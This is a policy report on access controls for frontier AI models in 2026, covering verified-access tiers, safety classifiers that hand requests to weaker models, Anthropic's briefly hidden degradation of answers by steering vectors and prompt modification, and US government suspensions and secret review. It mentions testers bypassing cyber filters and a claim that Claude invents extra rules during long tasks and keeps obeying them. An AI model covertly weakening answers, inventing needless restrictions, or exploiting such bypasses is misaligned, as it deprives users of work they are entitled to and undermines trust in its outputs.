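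METR, another testing organisation, did get a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such filters, but to evaluate the model before its release. An organisation allowed to test a model isn't necessarily allowed to use it for its own research.

These are a few comments from the first weeks after Fable's launch, and Anthropic has since loosened its filters. But the Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so it wouldn't help a researcher whose questions about AI or biology trigger a filter.

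Employees may not keep their advantage either. One reply to the essay pointed out that a company worried about spies could limit its best model to a small group of its own staff. Most of its safety researchers would then be in much the same position as outsiders.

### Are defenders worse off than attackers?

OpenAI announced the two Daybreak tiers in August to equip "trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers used AI at scale, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, then about a month old, without its system-level cyber filters.

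OpenAI has released better models since, but Blue users don't get reduced safeguards on the newest ones. The table shows the position at the end of November.

| OpenAI model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
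| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access with a separate approval |

Petra can't apply for Red, so she is limited to the middle column. In November, some researchers in her position said that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026).

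Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because Petra can download the same open-weight models as those attackers, and she also has GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. But a head start is supposed to give defenders something that attackers lack. If GPT-6 Sol refuses to write an exploit, Petra has to use an open-weight model, as the attackers do, and she has no head start on that task.

Her advantage on other tasks will also shrink unless OpenAI keeps adding newer models to the Blue tier. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one should match GPT-5.6 Sol between November 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals in the Blue tier, but gives no date.

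Cost is a separate obstacle, though critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can ask OpenAI for subsidised use through its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form. Applying guarantees neither the subsidy nor access to a model. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so the programme reaches far more people than Glasswing did in April, but the complaint is that some of them can do little with it.

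### Should private companies choose?

Some critics object to developers making these decisions, however well they make them. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* of a "permissioned frontier", where people can work with the best AI only if a few companies let them. He thinks most leaders of these companies are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". He was writing after Anthropic had secretly weakened Fable's answers to users it suspected of copying the model. He thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

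The choice of partners is also political. An American company looking for reliable defenders will naturally think of the firms that run the cloud services its own customers use. A citizen of a small country might want their national cybersecurity agency included. The company would then have to decide which governments to trust, and what to do about an elected government that has started to jail its opponents. Expertise in AI doesn't help much with these decisions, and voters can't remove a company that makes them badly.

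The best defense of Anthropic's selection is that somebody had to choose in April, because a head start requires giving the model to some people and not others, and no public body had the job of choosing them. Given that, it was reasonable for Anthropic to start with the makers of the most widely used software.

Anthropic also answered part of the objection by widening access. In June it admitted foreign organisations and put Fable 5 on general sale, and in October it let people apply for Mythos themselves. Being left off a company's list now keeps very few people from using the general abilities of these models.

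But the reply justifies letting Anthropic choose who gets access in an emergency, and by December the company had been choosing for eight months. It had enough time to write detailed evidence requirements for penetration-testing firms, so it could also have told refused applicants why. The US government now helps review applicants for the highest tier, but only Anthropic can still reconsider a refusal for anyone else.

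Leicht thinks security concerns and limited computing power would push any developer towards selective access, so he doesn't blame Anthropic's ambitions. He predicted that most users would get advanced AI only through restricted products, and full access only once the next generation was on its way. He has been wrong so far about general use, since any customer can build on Fable through its API, but he was close on cybersecurity. Anthropic's Enterprise customers got Mythos 5 inside a scanner they couldn't instruct. By the end of November, all of OpenAI's Red customers were eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, was open only to those with a separate approval.

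Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work on advanced AI. He admits that its budget couldn't match those of the largest companies. It would make researchers less dependent on those companies' permission, and would help the outside safety researchers most. It would help Petra less, because if the commons built a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos, it too would have to decide whether to give her access, and would need criteria, identity checks and a way to handle complaints.

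## How do access controls change the answers users receive?

Access controls change answers mainly by changing which model writes them. A customer who chooses Claude Fable 5 and asks for help with hacking usually gets a reply from an older, weaker model, with a notice. For a short time after Fable 5's June 2026 launch, Anthropic also weakened some of the model's own answers without telling users.

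### From request to answer

Suppose Petra, the hypothetical bug hunter, uses the public Fable 5 while Anthropic considers her application, and asks it whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a router's login page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes a small detector, called a probe, that screens every exchange. The probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags Petra's request, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation. The two results together determine whether the system stops Fable 5 from answering.

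This can also happen partway through a task. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers Petra's question, and she sees a notice naming the model. Programmers who use the API receive, by default, a refusal that gives the category of the problem. They can send the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback. If they set up neither option, their product may fail at that point.

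The substitute answer is much worse for some tasks than for others. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap was much smaller on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, where Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

Some programmers also get weaker answers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on coding tasks at the command line, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. The switch seems to have removed most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, although chance may explain part of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on changes to existing software projects, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost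 the same.

### One average, two users

At launch, Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions overall. Few people's work is representative of all sessions, so an individual user's rate may be higher or lower.

Suppose 1,000 people each use Fable 5 for 20 sessions a month. Of these people, 980 are like Ruth, an accountant, and the filters flag 3% of their sessions. The other 20 work in security or biology, like Petra, and the filters flag 90% of their sessions.

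| | People | Sessions a month | Flagged sessions | Flagged sessions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like Ruth | 980 | 19,600 | 588 | 0.6 |
| Users like Petra | 20 | 400 | 360 | 18 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20,000 | 948 | 0.9 |

The overall rate is 4.7%, in line with Anthropic's figure. Ruth sees a notice less than once a month and may think of it as a minor bug. Petra sees a notice in 18 of her 20 sessions, so for her job, choosing the more expensive Fable 5 mostly gets her Opus 4.8.

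The average has two other weaknesses. A session counts once whether the filters flag one question in it or fifty. If Petra gives up and takes her security work to another company's model, the rate falls even though the filters have not improved.

### Why the filters catch harmless work

When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a filter flags 99% of attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Out of a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 from attackers, but also 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless.

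Anthropic accepted more of these mistakes on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that someone who finds a minor way around the filters will then usually reach only the harmless requests in the margin, not help with an attack.

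Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that good and bad uses are often hard to tell apart. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with that step could look much like a request for help making a poison. Anthropic wrote that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

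This is a reasonable defence of a crude filter at launch. Ruth got a better model earlier, and the biologist still had Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model until then. But the biologist bore most of the burden of giving everyone else early access.

The filters also let some dangerous requests through. Within a few hours, testers from the UK's AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get a complete one. A skilled attacker may therefore get an answer that an ordinary student doesn't.

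### How much have the filters improved?

Fable 5's access controls initially became stricter. Anthropic had suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals covered by new US export controls. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a technique that Amazon researchers had used to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding and debugging than before, so programmers got weaker answers more often. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so attackers could get it elsewhere.

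In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or help a doctor with a clinical question, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. If Anthropic's tests resembled real use, about 85% or more of the biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that the company considered safe enough to answer two months later.

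Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gave the same 85% figure in September, probably for the same reduction, and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

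The 55% drop in blocks with Fable 5.2 in November is harder to interpret because sources describe it differently. TecAdmin describes it as a drop in blocks on legitimate requests, whereas Help Net Security gives the figure for blocks in general, which would also fall if the filter let more attackers through. If Anthropic is right that the safeguards are as robust as before, most of the reduction benefits honest users. For biology, the August cut and November's 40% cut would together bring blocks down to about 9% of the launch level (0.15 × 0.6), assuming that Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as Fable 5 did after August.

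Specialists have probably gained much less, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most of their specialist work. If the filters stopped flagging users like Ruth, fallbacks in the example would drop by 62%, but Petra would still see 18 notices a month. Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, as it did in June, although Anthropic has since released several better Opus models. The gap between the model Petra selects and the one that answers her blocked requests has therefore grown.

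OpenAI's public models also refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, and the company admits that its safeguards restrict some legitimate work. A refusal is less useful than a weaker answer, but users can tell that it isn't the best answer the model can produce.

Developers also redirect requests for reasons unrelated to safety. TecAdmin reports that from 1 December, Google answers requests for its retired Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers who read the announcement know which model they are getting and can choose another.

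### Stored conversations as a price of access

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Mythos-class models also affected people whose requests no filter flagged. It applied whether customers used the models through Anthropic or through another company's cloud service.

An attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless, so a filter that examines one conversation at a time may miss the pattern. Storing traffic lets Anthropic look across conversations. It also helps the company find false positives, so customers who accept the storage rule help make the filters more precise.

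Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data, to log every time a staff member looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, but customers mostly can't verify that it keeps these promises.

A law firm that couldn't accept the storage rule had to use an older model for everything, including questions the classifiers would not have affected, so the rule limited the firm more than the classifiers did. Anthropic later exempted eligible customers, which suggests that it came to see the rule as too burdensome for some of them.

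### The hidden limits of June 2026

The 319-page system card published for Fable 5 on launch day included a paragraph about a different kind of safeguard. Willison (2026) quoted it the next day, after a post by Jonathon Ready drew attention to it. The safeguard covered requests aimed at developing frontier large language models (LLMs), the most advanced models of the kind Anthropic sells. The examples were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

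For these requests, Fable 5 would not hand over to another model, and users would see no notice. The model would answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three ways of doing this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, so it answers a slightly different request from the one the user typed.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
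- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which here would make the model worse at one kind of work.

Anthropic otherwise expected little effect on the model's behaviour. In the original card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it promised that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests". That was true only if an answer can be helpful after its provider has deliberately made it worse at what the user asked for.

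The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Like the 5% figure, this is an average that understates the effect on the organisations affected. If they used Fable 5 as much as others did, the limits would have affected at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average, which they may well have been.

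AI researchers and developers objected within hours. On 10 June Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It revised the system card on 11 June.

Anthropic restricted these requests because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equal safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but that would not stop companies willing to break the terms. Anthropic had separate reasons for hiding the restriction.

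Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison quotes. Users can probe a visible safeguard because they learn from each notice which wording fails, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard doesn't give users that feedback, so the developer can aim it more narrowly, with fewer false positives, and launch earlier. Anthropic called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff".

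The technical argument is sound but limited. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But a user who gets a visible false positive can complain, rephrase the question or go to a competitor. When the limits were hidden, a student whose training code ran badly might have spent a week looking for their own mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic could have counted such cases, so users could not test its claim of "very few false positives".

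### Which requests did Anthropic weaken in secret?

Accounts of the episode disagree about this. The Stimson Center wrote that Fable 5 at first notified users of every downgrade except those for distillation.

The system card contradicts this, and the Stimson Center evidently confused distillation with frontier LLM development. The card originally listed distillation, cybersecurity and biology as topics with visible safeguards, unlike frontier LLM development, whose safeguard was hidden. Anthropic's launch announcement also listed distillation among the requests that would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The corrected card still lists distillation and frontier LLM development as separate topics, and its list of changes records a new safeguard only for frontier LLM development.

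The mistake makes the episode look milder than it was. A distillation filter targets people who copy Claude, but the hidden limits could affect someone who only wanted help with software for training their own model.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected only to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called the visible filters frustrating but said Anthropic was within its power to use them. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and said he could no longer trust it for his own work on building models. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, a change Anthropic made a day later.

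*Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile". He also thought it strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate AI risk to justify monopolistic behaviour. People who suspect the motive for one filter are also likely to doubt the reasons Anthropic gives for its other safeguards.

Others objected to the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Andrew Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons but accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to hinder possible competitors. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had benefited from open research, including the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. His former team at Google Brain had published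 that paper freely. He compared the rule to Microsoft forbidding customers to use its tools to write competing software. He also counted the storage requirement among the sudden changes that made developers wonder whether they could rely on any single provider.

One weakness in the comparison with Microsoft is that a word processor doesn't help anyone build a dangerous product, whereas Anthropic thinks a rival's next model could be one. If Anthropic is right, it has a reason to restrict this use that Microsoft lacks. Mowshowitz accepted that reason. He thought Anthropic could legitimately keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if its motive was partly competitive, and that its serious mistake was hiding the restriction.

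Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that because Anthropic still lets its own staff use its best model for frontier research, the frontier keeps advancing and the company's lead grows. Anthropic could reply that it worries about developers with weaker safeguards than its own, but the classifier screens requests by topic, regardless of how careful the person asking is. It also does little to slow OpenAI or Google, which have strong models of their own. It most slows groups without such a model, such as university researchers, who are the least likely to build the systems Anthropic fears.

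Suspicion continued after the reversal. In November, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He blamed part of the trouble on excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work, and recommended asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

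That explanation is plausible, since Opus 5.5 isn't a Mythos-class model and Anthropic has no obvious reason to obstruct its own staff. But users can't check it, and since June they have had a new reason to wonder.

### Harm, business and opinion

A developer might alter an answer to prevent harm to other people, to protect its own business, or to influence what users think. The table compares the four topics on which Anthropic restricted Fable 5 at launch.

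| Topic | Anthropic's stated reason | Notice to users at launch | Whom the restriction could protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model could make attacks easier and cheaper | Yes | Possible victims |
| Biology and chemistry | The model could help people develop weapons | Yes | Possible victims |
| Distillation | Copies could spread without safeguards | Yes | Possible victims and Anthropic |
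| Frontier LLM development | Rivals could build risky models faster, without equal safeguards | No | Possible victims and Anthropic |

The evidence for restricting access to prevent harm is strongest in cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own tests, the unrestricted model was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute found it better at attacking small, weakly secured networks than any publicly available model it had tested. The evidence is weaker in biology. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. That supports some restriction, but gives little support for one so broad that it stopped Fable 5 from explaining a blood test.

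The evidence also shows that some restrictions protect Anthropic's business. One heading in the system card labels the hidden limits "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic has programmes that give vetted security workers and biologists fewer safeguards, but neither covers frontier LLM development, so a careful rival can't use them to get past that filter. This doesn't prove that the safety reason was a pretext. In February, four months before the launch, Anthropic had written about the danger of speeding up other developers. Safety and commercial motives would both lead to the same rule, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

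There is no comparable evidence that Anthropic used these controls to shape opinion. None of the four classifiers targets political views, and according to the system card, the models performed much like earlier ones on tests of bias and integrity, which include political even-handedness. The Stimson Center fears that companies will control what kinds of answers people get, but the only documented example is in technical work, not politics.

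The tests don't rule out hidden steering on other subjects, because the methods Anthropic used in June could be applied there too. For instance, a developer could train a steering vector to make a model favor one political party. Researchers might notice by asking several models the same questions, but the June episode doesn't help much in judging how likely they are to notice, because Ready learned of the hidden limits from Anthropic's own system card. A developer that wanted to influence opinion would presumably leave out that disclosure.

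## What happened when the US government took part in release decisions?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to switch both models off for everyone. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13. The government explained little about either decision, and it has kept its rules for reviewing later models secret.

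### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. News reports disagreed about whether the order required review before release. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) contradicts itself by saying that companies "would be required to submit" their models "on a voluntary review basis".

The text of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes review voluntary. It applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Federal agencies had to design a framework through which developers can:

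- ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. But the order gives companies no rights they could enforce against the government in court.

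The 30-day limit applies only to how long the government has a model before the trusted partners do, so the public could wait longer. A developer could give officials access for a month, then give the partners access for another three months before public release, and still comply with the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the test and the framework. The order has no end date.

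The test improves in one respect on the previous federal threshold, which was the amount of computing used to train a model, 10²⁶ operations (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers can measure that in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger, because further training that needs little computing can make a model much more capable. Testing what a model can do to computer systems is closer to the actual concern. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, calls this a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order. But the new threshold is classified, so developers can't use it to work out whether their next model will be covered.

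The White House denied overseeing AI models at all, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) described its executive order only as "voluntary in form", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system that developers could not refuse. Its author had argued this when Trump signed the order, and saw the later restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

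### How Anthropic's models went offline

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

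American export rules restrict sending controlled technology abroad, and they can also treat giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned customers that checking who logs in would not be enough. If an American company had built Fable 5 into its sales software, a colleague in Toronto who used that software would be using the controlled model without opening Claude.

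The US government gave Anthropic no written explanation of the specific danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's evidence was verbal and concerned one narrow way around the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The evidence came from Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic blocked their technique before the model became available again.

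The company complied but disagreed. It argued that all developers' safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, so recalling models because of them would stop almost every new release. It also said that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the other models it had tested, and the government published nothing to contradict its account. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the finding was as minor as this suggests, it did not justify taking a model away from everyone.

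The government may have had unpublished information. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a report, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to access Mythos's capabilities. That would explain the hurry, but nobody has confirmed it.

Even then, a ban by nationality would be an odd remedy for a bypass. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Lyon lost it. The directive also did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic rated as roughly comparable to Mythos 5 and had already given to foreign organisations without the public model's filters. Anthropic had vetted those organisations, but the directive made no exception for vetted foreign users of Mythos 5.

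### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes them as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic made three promises in return: it would search for security risks and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and alert the government when it saw malicious use. Anthropic also published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued existing work. It promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the government could test both before a broad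 release. It also promised to tell the government about serious bypasses of safeguards and to supply staff and computing power for joint research.

The order had let developers choose whether to give such access. Anthropic promised it after 18 days under export controls. The company may well have wanted to do much of this anyway, and earlier testing by a capable public body is probably good for safety. But Anthropic made the promise while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market, so it can't be called "voluntary" without qualification.

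The government continued to influence who used Mythos 5 after it lifted the controls. Anthropic wrote in its 30 June announcement that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to the rest of its partners, American and foreign. The Commerce Department no longer required a licence by then, so an informal understanding had apparently replaced the legal restriction, at least for those partners.

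### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

The government made a request to OpenAI but did not issue an order. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including at meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that it would start with only about 20 customers or that officials would have to approve each one.

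OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly. At the government's request, the company began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording describes telling the government who was taking part, rather than asking for its permission. Axios' account is probably closer to what happened, since it includes OpenAI's surprise at the approvals. Neither account makes clear whether officials rejected anyone.

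OpenAI accepted the limits as the fastest way to a broad release, but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The model had not reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework, but the company cited the model's increased capabilities and the uncertainty of tests as reasons for a phased release. Quartz, citing Axios, reported that the Trump administration then approved the public launch, which took place on 9 July.

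These events resemble the procedure in the executive order. The government saw the model first and helped choose the early partners, and the public got access last. But the agencies had not finished the framework, so OpenAI had no rules on how long the process could take. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

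### The secret framework

The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers closed models but exempts open-source ones. Officials test a model in a secure environment for 30 days, during which the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

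If the report is right, the exemption makes little sense as a security measure, because developers can't recall published weights. But it protects open models from the kind of control their supporters fear, and the government may have wanted that.

The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the big developers have read the rules, while open-source developers had little part in the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework, but it was still secret in mid-October. At that point, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments.

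It is hard to establish what the government did about the releases of September to November, because outsiders learn about a review mainly when a developer chooses to mention it, as OpenAI did in June. De Mooy cites a report that the administration told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI published results on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that summer, so any such instruction can't have covered every assessment.

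The joint review of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized tier is the clearest sign that the government still has a role in access. That tier concerns attacks on critical systems, an area where a government has an obvious interest.

Public accounts of the new models are less conclusive. Help Net Security names the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release in November. None of them belongs to the US government, but the government may still have taken part, because a classified review might not appear in such a list. The list is relevant to one of Conner's questions, because Anthropic was evidently still able to share a new model with a British government body before releasing it to the public.

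The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies on 29 September seems to have little bearing on access. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police. Its main provisions are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which determines who may use a model or when a restriction ends. An auditor could examine how a company treats applicants for access, but that would depend on what the company asks the auditor to do.

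### Developer control and government control compared

The table compares restrictions that developers chose themselves with the two ways in which the government intervened.

| | Developer's own restriction | Export control directive | Government request or framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The company's freedom to choose customers, and its terms of service | Export control powers of the Commerce Department | None that compels the developer |
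| Published reasons | Test results and a general explanation, but few reasons for individual refusals | National security, without details | None for GPT-5.6; the later framework is secret |
| Means of appeal | A new application to the same company | No published route; Anthropic negotiated | None known |
| End date | None; depends on the company's judgement of its safeguards | None announced; lifted after 18 days | Up to 30 days for the government's own preview; no limit on the partner stage |

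The government has a better formal claim than the companies to make these decisions. Voters can eventually replace it, courts can review what it does, and it can apply one rule to every company. In June it used few of these advantages. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it had at least published a long report on what the model could do, so critics could dispute the evidence. Critics had much less to dispute in the government's letter, which cited national security.

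Courts offer little protection against a short suspension, whether or not it is lawful. Anthropic was already suing the government over a separate Pentagon decision, and that case was unresolved when the directive arrived. A lawsuit about Fable 5 would probably have lasted much longer than the suspension.

A government's restriction is also harder to get around than a company's. If Anthropic refuses Petra, the independent bug hunter, she can apply to OpenAI. But if the government decides a class of models is too dangerous for people like her, it can restrict every American developer that sells one.

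Government review does not have to be secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, a published law whose Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. American export controls are also a precedent. De Mooy points out that for decades the encryption key lengths subject to control were public, so companies could look up whether a product was covered, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified.

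### Why involve the government at all?

If a model helps someone attack a hospital, its developer suffers only part of the harm, but the developer gets most of the revenue from an early release. That is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers. The NSA and similar agencies also know things about hostile hackers that Anthropic and OpenAI don't, such as which groups are trying to get around a model's safeguards and what they would attack. De Mooy criticises the framework's secrecy but accepts review before release in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses.

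Industry reaction was mixed. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents large software and AI companies. She welcomed a voluntary, phased approach that puts critical infrastructure first.

A government can also help people whom developers overlook. Small clinics and local water companies had little chance of being chosen as partners under Anthropic's selection process. In the order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would check reported software flaws and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse could help overloaded open-source maintainers more than another month of restricted access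 would.

These arguments support testing a model before release much more than recalling it afterwards. By 12 June, customers had begun to build Fable 5 into their work, and any attackers had already had three days to look for its weak points. There is also no public evidence that either intervention made anyone safer. According to Anthropic's tests, the bypass it had to block gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. The restriction on GPT-5.6 gave the approved companies a head start of only 13 days.

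### Did the government punish Anthropic?

The suspension came during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

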